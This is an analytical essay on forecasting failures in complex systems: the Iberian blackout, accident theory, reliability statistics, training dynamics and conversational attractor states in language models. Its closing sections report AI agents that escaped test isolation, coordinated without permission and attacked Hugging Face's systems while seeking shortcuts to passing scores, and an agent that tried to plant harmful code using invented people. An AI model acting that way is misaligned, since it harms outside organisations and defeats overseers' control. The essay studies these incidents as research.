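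| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Local networks draw more power, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
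| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, completing the separation | |

The three large disconnections between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18 removed 2,010 megawatts (MW), equal to 8% of Spanish demand. Spain then lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The loss grew because each disconnection raised the voltage further. The disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded. The higher voltage then disconnected other plants.

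Most controls that should have opposed this rise were weak or slow. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At the upper end of the range of ratios they used, cutting output by 500 MW also cut reactive power absorption by about 100 megavars. The rules required large conventional generators to meet their targets for absorbing reactive power 75% of the time, but some did not and faced no financial penalty. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest manually, which would have taken minutes, while the amplifying feedback took seconds.

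The grid looks nearly decomposable with respect to voltage, which is largely local. But when power plants disconnected, power flows and frequency also changed, and these link the whole network. Portugal's first disconnections came at 12:33:18, and the country lost power a few seconds later. Protective devices on the French border stopped the collapse from spreading, and the rest of Europe experienced no significant disturbance.

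### What engineers had anticipated

Engineers understood the individual mechanisms. In slides on the blackout, Bialek (2026) stresses that the rise in voltage "was NOT unexpected", since lighter loads on power lines are known to raise voltage. Bialek blames an unexpected interaction between the oscillations and the voltage. A separate analysis, *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), reproduces the collapse on a standard test model of a grid, but reconstructing a failure is easier than forecasting it because the researchers already know which mechanisms to include.

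Engineers had studied low voltage much more than high voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the emergency plans dealt mainly with a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. The plans worked as designed on the day, but cutting off customers, which had helped in 2021, reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage further. The investigation found that blocking these cuts would not have prevented the blackout.

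Models of the grid could also represent its parts incorrectly. Transmission voltages in Spain stayed below the legal maximum of 435 kV until 12:33:18, and plants should have stayed connected up to that voltage. Some disconnected early because their owners had set their protection to trip below the required voltage. Others may have been exposed to higher voltages on their side of a transformer. Grid operators could not monitor most rooftop solar panels, and the investigators could not establish why many of the plants had disconnected.

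Some commentators blamed the Iberian blackout on the amount of renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, published by the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects both explanations. The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia, but that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

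EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that voltages in Spain had exceeded their limits for several years, most notably in the weeks before the blackout, and had sometimes disconnected plants or customers. On the day of the blackout, fewer scheduled generators could control voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025, and operators switched lines and equipment by hand more than 100 times during the morning. Two large Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and blame was in dispute. Red Eléctrica's own report (2025) attributed the collapse to a series of events that went far beyond the N−1 criterion. Both accounts come from interested parties. Red Eléctrica is right about the number of failures, but the earlier disconnections caused the later ones, so the failures were not independent.

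The blackout fits highly optimised tolerance in one respect, since the grid's defences were strong against a shortage of generation and weak against high voltage. But an efficient design does not require incorrect protection settings or missed targets. Better controls were already available, and Portugal required its larger wind and solar plants to help control voltage. The failure therefore looks more like the result of particular choices than of a grid operating at a critical point, though one blackout cannot rule out criticality as an explanation for blackouts in general.

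Engineers have also predicted instability that did not occur. Bialek writes that around 2010 they agreed a grid would have serious problems if it took more than about 20–25% of its power from wind and sun. The limit in Ireland is now 80%. He still expects more surprises, because nobody fully understands how thousands of electronic controllers behave together.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

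In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts both interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, so that one event quickly leads to the next. Backups and alarms may not help, because they add further interactions. Perrow had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way that the operators could not understand at the time.

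He also argued that the two properties make opposite demands on an organisation. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow a central plan immediately. On this view, better management can make accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them.

Researchers at Berkeley studied why some organisations that do hazardous work rarely fail. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described three of them: air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity company. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. During busy or dangerous periods, authority passed from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem, which weakens Perrow's argument that an organisation cannot combine central control with local discretion.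 The researchers expected organisations with these habits to operate for long periods without a serious accident.

The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow did not say how often normal accidents should happen, so an accident supports his theory but a clean record does not refute it. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good records, and the same habits might be common in organisations that failed. A fair test would rate many systems for coupling, complexity and working habits in advance, then compare their accident rates. This would need a lot of data. For example, it takes about 3,000 plant-years without an accident, such as 100 plants over 30 years, to show that a rate above one per 1,000 plant-years is unlikely.

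Near misses provide more data, but people interpret them differently. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear arsenal, which has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The guard's alarm set off others at nearby bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. Sagan considered such episodes evidence for Perrow's theory, since a safety device had created the danger. But someone also noticed the error and acted in time, as the Berkeley researchers would expect.

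The Iberian blackout supports part of each theory. Measures against one problem made another worse, and the collapse was too fast for anyone to intervene, much as Perrow describes. But years of excessive voltages gave the organisations involved a chance to learn, and the panel recommends that operators now investigate every unexpected disconnection. Larger reserves prevented the cascade in the panel's simulations, which shows that this accident was avoidable, but Perrow's claim is that a system of this kind cannot avoid all such accidents indefinitely.

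### What a clean record supports

Suppose that a system fails at an unknown but constant rate λ. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Suppose also that, before it starts, every value of λ seems equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). The probability of surviving s more hours is therefore

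∫e^(−λ(t+s))dλ / ∫e^(−λt)dλ = t/(t + s)

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability is 1/2 for the next 1,000 hours and 0.99 for the next 10. The clean record improves the evidence about the failure rate, not the rate itself.

The table shows how much the starting assumption, or prior, matters after 1,000 failure-free hours of operation. One alternative prior gives more weight to low failure rates. The other adds design evidence equivalent to 9,000 more failure-free hours.

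| Further hours | Flat prior | Prior proportional to 1/√λ | Flat prior with design evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

All three assumptions give nearly the same answer for periods much shorter than the record, but for much longer periods the answer depends mainly on prior beliefs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied this reasoning to software on which lives depend. Their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), gives the immediate reason, which was a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour. With a flat prior, a system must run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to justify even odds that it will survive another billion. Running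 1,000 copies would reduce this to 114 years, but only if all the copies worked under the same conditions and failed independently.

Such software may well meet the requirement, and Littlewood and Strigini did not conclude otherwise. But testing cannot show that it does, and they doubted that other kinds of evidence could fill so large a gap. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability by such testing.

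The formula assumes that future conditions will match those during the record. A software update, a new group of users or, for an AI agent, a new set of tools can change the failure rate, and it is then unclear how many of the earlier hours still count.

Before the Iberian blackout, Europe had gone about 7,900 days without one as large. The formula therefore gives a 99.99% chance of getting through the next day and a 50% chance of getting through the next 7,900. But Spain's share of wind and solar power had grown during those years, and in March 2025 one of its electricity markets moved from hourly to 15-minute trading, which can make plants change their output more often. Counting only the 40 or so days since that change gives a chance of about 98% for the next day and 50% for the next 40. That is too pessimistic, because most of the grid was the same as before, but counting every day since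 2003 equally is too optimistic. Choosing a figure in between requires knowing how the grid works, not just how long it has gone without a blackout.

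## Laboratory measurements of AI models

Landgrebe and Smith treat a trained AI model as a deterministic machine, whereas Simon's example of a complex digital system is a neural network still in training. A model whose output becomes its next input is a third system. Each of the three has its own state and its own rule for how that state changes, so the stability of one is poor evidence for the stability of the others.

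| System | What changes over time | What stability means |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the model's weights | small displacements of the weights die out |
| Trained model with fixed weights | nothing from one question to the next | a small change in the question or the calculation makes little difference to the answer |
| Closed loop | the text that the model reads and adds to | the text returns to the same pattern after a disturbance |

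A neural network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to its input. A large language model reads a text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Even a single answer is therefore produced by a loop, which ends after a limited number of steps.

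### Training at the edge of stability

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors on a set of examples. The simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a short way downhill on the loss. Suppose that there is only one weight, at a distance x from its best value, and that the loss is ½hx², where h is the curvature of the valley. The slope is hx, so with a step size of η each step changes the distance by the rule

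x → (1 − ηh)x

The weight settles if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, which requires h to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At h = 15 the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom of the valley but halves the distance to it. At h = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the bottom as at the start.

A real network has a curvature in every direction of its state space, and the largest, called the sharpness, determines whether gradient descent is locally stable. The traditional explanation of why training works was that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

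*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sharpness of the loss tended to rise during training until it reached the limit for stable gradient descent. The weights then swung back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, and the swings grew until the loss jumped. But the loss kept falling over longer spans, although it often rose from one step to the next, and the sharpness hovered at the limit or just above it. Reducing the step size raised the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again. Very small steps avoided the instability, but in one comparison training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

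Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the swings stop growing. The curvature of a real loss surface varies from place to place. When the weights swing a distance x to either side of a midpoint, the average slope they meet is approximately

∇L + ½⟨x²⟩∇S

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss at the midpoint, ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness S rises fastest, and ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared size of the swings. The direct effects of swinging left and right cancel, but the second term is the same on both sides of the midpoint. Since gradient descent moves downhill, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

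Suppose ordinary training raises the sharpness by 0.02 per step, and swings of size x lower it by 2x². The two effects balance when x² averages 0.01, which means swings of about 0.1. If the swings are smaller than this, the sharpness rises and they grow, and if they are larger, the sharpness falls and they shrink.

When several directions reach the limit at once, their swings affect one another and are often chaotic. The central flow is an equation that includes the average effect of these swings but not the individual swings. In the experiments, the weights stayed close to the path this equation predicted, but drifted away from the path predicted by a calculation that ignored the swings.

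Training is therefore locally unstable but predictable on average. The prediction is more specific than a climate average because it gives the smoothed path of a single run from its starting weights. It also gives an approximate upper bound of 2/η on the sharpness. It doesn't give the exact weights at a given step, and it was not designed to predict the finished model's answers.

Both papers mainly concern training that uses all the examples at every step, whereas developers almost always use a random batch, which adds noise. The 2021 paper notes that with random batches the sharpness does not settle at any fixed value, although the step size still influences it. The derivation of the central flow is also informal and is supported by experiments. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a rigorous analysis, but of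 a simple function that behaves similarly rather than of a neural network.

Like the sandpile, gradient descent moves to a boundary on its own. This boundary separates step sizes that are small enough from those that are too large. It is different from the edge of chaos that some researchers consider necessary for computation, and a network trained this way may still respond smoothly to its inputs.

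### One question, several answers

A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question because the program running it usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token.

Some variation remains even then, because computers round numbers. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many other users' requests they are handling. The resulting error matters most when two tokens are almost tied, because it can change which one ranks first, which affects all the tokens that follow.

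A model can give different answers to the same question because it samples them at random, so the variation is not evidence of chaos. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, it will answer "no" in about 30% of runs, and a small change to the question may not change that share. Chaos involves no chance. To distinguish chaos from random sampling, researchers could fix the random numbers and the order of calculation, check that repeated runs agree exactly, then change one word and measure how the gap between the texts grows. A near tie between two answers resembles a start near a basin boundary in Groisman's ring, which is sensitive to small errors but never chaotic.

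The most detailed recent measurements are of AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal through a program that runs them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times.

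The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. An agent scores 1 if it either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. The table compares two imaginary agents over many runs.

| Measure | Succeeds in 80% of runs on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest |
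|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 33% | 80% |

With only five runs per task, chance raises the score. An agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would score about 0.2 on average.

Outcome consistency was low in all 15 models. Across repeated runs, the models took similar kinds of action, such as searching or reading a file, but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

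Landgrebe and Smith's description of deployed models as deterministic is therefore wrong for many models as people use them. It could be right for a model that runs at zero temperature and always does its calculations in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but the makers of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users change it. For those models, the results don't show whether differences between runs came from random draws or from rounding. Web pages and simulated customers may also differ between runs.

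The researchers also had another model write five paraphrases of each instruction. Some agents did noticeably worse with the paraphrases, although the newest ones were generally a little better. The same agents coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%. A person might expect a failed database request to cause more trouble than a change from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

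The score for wording compares average success before and after paraphrasing, so it can miss changes on individual tasks. An agent that solved only the first half of a test with one wording, and only the second half with another, would get a perfect score.

### Averages and single tasks

An agent's success rate can be easy to predict even if nobody can tell which tasks will fail. If 10,000 independent tasks each have an 80% chance of success, the overall rate will be between 79% and 81% about 99% of the time. This may be enough for someone who checks the results and repeats the failures, but a customer waiting for one refund needs to know whether that refund will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants, whose work a person reviews, and agents that act on their own.

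Confidence ratings could help identify which individual tasks failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how likely it was to have succeeded, then judged the ratings on calibration and discrimination. Ratings are well calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that, for example, 80% of the tasks rated at 80% succeed. They discriminate well if successful tasks get higher ratings than failed ones. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and rates every one at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding the failures.

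Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they estimate their average success more accurately. Discrimination, the ability to identify their own mistakes, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on the open-ended tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

A combined score for consistency, robustness and confidence rose only slightly over the 24 months of releases, and much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used one program for running agents on each test, and a different one might have produced different results. The τ-bench sample is also small, with 26 tasks, so a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points even if every task always has the same outcome.

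The tests can contain errors. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Removing these tasks improved the agents' measured accuracy and calibration. An agent that solves a task correctly but is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key looks overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues also counted rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But such counts give only a weak bound on future behaviour. An agent that broke no rules in 130 independent runs, equivalent to five attempts at each of 26 tasks, could still break a rule in 2.3% of runs. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the true bound is weaker.

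Rare failures are especially hard to judge if a few of them are much worse than the rest, a pattern that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes as common among agents. Suppose that 999 failures in 1,000 cost £10 and the other costs £1 million. The average cost is about £1,010, but a sample of 200 failures has an 82% chance of containing only £10 failures, which would put the average at £10. According to the same paper, rankings of agents can also change with the choice and difficulty of tasks, so even an average is predictable only for tasks like those in the test.

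### Paraphrasing in a loop

In the simplest closed loop, a model paraphrases a text, then paraphrases its own paraphrase, and so on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that the wording usually settles into alternating between two similar versions instead of drifting further and further from the original.

The experiment ran 15 rounds on 1,000 English sentences with eight models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. The periodicity score compares each text with the one from two rounds earlier. It equals 1 if the two are always identical, and falls as more edits are needed to turn one into the other. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama-3-70B, one of the least repetitive, scored 0.60. The alternation is therefore usually approximate. For example, one sentence kept switching between "safeguard" and "protection", with small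 changes elsewhere.

The instruction favours a two-step cycle because a paraphrase must differ from the text it rewrites but can repeat the version before that. When the researchers also showed the model this earlier version and asked for something different from both, the cycle had three steps.

The method for choosing each paraphrase also favoured repetition. The model generated ten candidates per round, and the researchers kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the pattern.

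Wang and colleagues tested whether disturbances could break the cycle. They raised the temperature, switched between four instructions and alternated between four models, and the two-step pattern persisted each time. They also edited 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words.

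These are good tests of robustness, but the periodicity score doesn't show that there is an attractor. Under the rule x → −x, every starting value other than zero gives a perfect two-step cycle, so the score would be 1. But if a push moves x from 3 to 3.5, the system then alternates between 3.5 and −3.5. It never returns to its old cycle, so that cycle is not an attractor. A language model could similarly settle into a new pair of sentences after each edit.

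Other measurements make this less likely. As the rounds went on, the model became more certain of each paraphrase and its ten candidates became more alike, which suggests that many possible wordings lead to a few preferred ones. Researchers could settle the question by editing one of two identical texts once, continuing both loops, and checking whether the texts become the same again. The result lets researchers predict typical behaviour and, once the cycle has formed, much of the next version's wording.

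### Models in conversation with themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a system card reporting tests of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers analysed 200 conversations in which two copies of the model talked freely for 30 turns. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

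Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The 90–100% range refers to discussions of consciousness, and Anthropic gave no exact share for the final state. That state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, so it can arise from very different starting texts.

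A small bias could be enough to produce the pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the model leans slightly towards spiritual themes, and that each copy builds on what the other has just written. If such themes started at 1% of the conversation and their odds rose by 30% each turn, they would make up 6% after 7 turns and 96% after 30. This would fit what Anthropic also observed when the copies could end the conversation at any time: they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. But the 30% rate is only an illustration, and other explanations could produce a similar rise.

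Researchers could test this explanation by changing the subject at turn 30. If that cut the odds to a hundredth of their value, the odds should recover in about 18 turns at the same rate. Such a recovery would be good evidence for an attractor. Anthropic's results show that many conversations reach the same state, but not that they return to it after a disturbance.

Other models also behave this way. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of six models, each from a different company, and several models converged on the same spiritual themes. The researchers then added questions to the end of the finished conversations. The conversations had changed the models' answers about the nature of the world, and those that had reached the spiritual state led to the safest responses to harmful requests. The state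 can therefore affect a model's later behaviour, even on an unrelated subject.

Newer Claude models seem to talk mostly about other subjects. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the most common topic in 200 conversations per model was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 (about 35%), "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). The figure for Opus 4 is far below 90%, perhaps because the later tests gave each conversation a single main topic or used different opening instructions. If the summary is accurate, a forecast based on one model may not hold for its successor.

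### Drift in longer debates

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for end states in ordinary arguments. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns with a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies started in a similar region of this 384-dimensional space, then moved towards a different region for each model.

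As evidence that the regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the squared spread of one model's own responses. They report a ratio above 1 for every model, from 1.50 to 4.08. But this ratio is above 1 for any two sets of points that have some spread, even if the sets are identical. For example, if two models' responses both lie at −1 and 1 on a line, the spread is 1 and the average squared distance between the sets is 2, so the ratio is 2.

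Ko and Geiping have to rely on other evidence, such as plots in which the paths visibly separate. The pattern also remained when they replaced the two sides of the debate with neutral roles, and three runs of each selected debate ended in similar regions. This supports the claim that each model has a typical way of ending a debate. It doesn't show that the responses had stopped changing by turn 20, or that they would return after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping themselves use "attractor" as an analogy.

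A model's usual style depends on its partner. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew others towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. Testing GPT-4.1 nano only with copies of itself is therefore a poor way to predict its behaviour in a mixed group.

Drift can also start early. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in models' internal activity along which the models drift from their usual assistant role, especially when discussing their own nature or talking with vulnerable users.

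*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) uses "attractor" more loosely, for a state in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models describe having experiences after a prompt that directs their attention to themselves. The descriptions are similar across models, but a prompt that reliably produces a certain kind of answer does not show that a model would return to that state by itself.

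An apparent end state can also come from the experimental setup. On the forum LessWrong, wyatt_walls questioned an end state reported for Claude Opus 4.5 because the model's response began with a statement that the conversation had finished. The commenter also suspected that the researchers had used a different opening instruction from the one they reported.

For a given model and setup, these experiments allow reasonable predictions of typical subjects and style, but not of the exact text. In the Claude Opus 4 conversations, profuse thanks usually came before the spiritual stage, which gives some warning of the change. The results don't show how long that stage would last, because the researchers stopped the conversations after a fixed number of turns.

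Pooling many short conversations could help, as pooling the records of many nuclear plants does, but only if the chance of leaving that stage is the same at every turn. That chance may change, because the text keeps growing and a model can process only a limited amount of it at once.

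## AI agents in use

An AI agent in use can run for days, change files and websites, and interact with people and other agents. Its developer may also replace the underlying model with a new version. Laboratory tests usually hold most of these conditions fixed, so an agent that behaves stably in a test may not do so in use.

### Whether neural networks resist engineering

Some AI researchers argued in 2023 that ordinary engineering is not enough to make AI models safe, because deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts adjust to their surroundings and to one another. Engineers usually make a machine safe with reliable parts, separate modules and backups. The researchers argued that these methods fail in complex adaptive systems because feedback can cancel or distort an intervention, and because the behaviour of the whole cannot easily be traced to individual parts.

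A network's weights adjust to one another during training. Networks often learn several copies of the same function, so disabling one may change little. New abilities and faults appear as networks grow, and researchers noticed some of them, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, only after large-scale testing. Users and companies add further feedback. People look for prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and a writing style that AI assistants make easy may spread until it fills later models' training data.

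Supporters of the argument accept that the analogy is weak in one respect, because a single artificial neuron is not an adaptive agent in the way that a person, company or bacterium is. In 2023 they also accepted that neural networks did not yet commonly resist change or develop unintended goals, though they expected both to happen.

Critics reply that the argument is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand or control. Rapaport made a similar objection to Landgrebe and Smith. The critics add that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control. A city that widens a road and gets more traffic can use that experience in its next plan. They also question the claim that modules don't work. The separation of powers has not prevented every abuse by the US government, but it should be judged against a government without it. This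 is a good objection, and it is supported by the Iberian blackout, in which protective devices at the French border kept the collapse from spreading.

The argument needs adaptation but not instability. Several of its examples are systems that return to their old behaviour when someone tries to change them, as when new drivers fill a new road. Suppose that a quantity x returns to its usual value x₀ at rate k, and that a policy pushes it at a constant rate u:

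dx/dt = −k(x − x₀) + u

The quantity settles at x₀ + u/k, where k is the strength of its self-regulation. If k is ten times as large, the same policy moves the quantity a tenth as far. Such a system is hard to steer because it is stable, but anyone who has measured k can predict how it will respond. Adaptation makes prediction difficult when nobody has measured how the system adapts, or when the system keeps finding new ways to adapt.

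Neural networks adapt in the most literal sense during training, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. A model in use can still respond to text that other agents write, even if its weights are fixed.

### The same agent under different conditions

An agent's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks it receives. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 0.01% of ordinary tasks and 20% of impossible ones. A test with no impossible tasks will give a failure rate of about 0.01%. If 1% of the tasks in actual use are impossible, the same agent will break its instructions in about 0.21% of tasks, 21 times as often as in the test.

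New tools, other agents and different incentives can also change the rate for each kind of task. An agent without internet access cannot message strangers, even if it would often do so with access. Two incidents in July 2026 involved several such changes at once.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

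The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July one of these agents left a request for help where others could read it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

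The share of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this, because joining depended on what other agents had written.

Some agents read the board, described the attack as unethical and refused to help. Another agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

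OpenAI says four of the agents' behaviours contributed to the incident: they looked for shortcuts to a passing score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits OpenAI's explanation, although agents with unsolved tasks may also have run for longer, which would have given them more time to find the board.

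Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, because they had worked out how the test generated its answers. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not actually check for use of the intended weakness, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Someone trying to predict the agents' behaviour would have needed to know what they assumed about the scoring as well as how it worked.

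OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran in the normal ChatGPT program with its standard instructions. A rate measured in one of these settings is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in the other.

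OpenAI set the period that the independent investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not check OpenAI's account. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They found mistakes in its analysis and expect that others remain. The approximate numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did.

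### What 10 runs out of 122 can estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm outside the test.

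Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The table shows what these numbers would imply if all the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
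| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The overall share of 8% estimates how often such behaviour would occur if AISI repeated the same tests with the same mix of models. With Mythos 5 alone, the estimate would be 21%. Even the ranges around these estimates are too narrow, because the runs were not independent, and the ten affected runs therefore contain less information than ten separate cases would. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for using its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

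The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The mistake cannot fully explain the agents' unsanctioned actions, because they also took such actions in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

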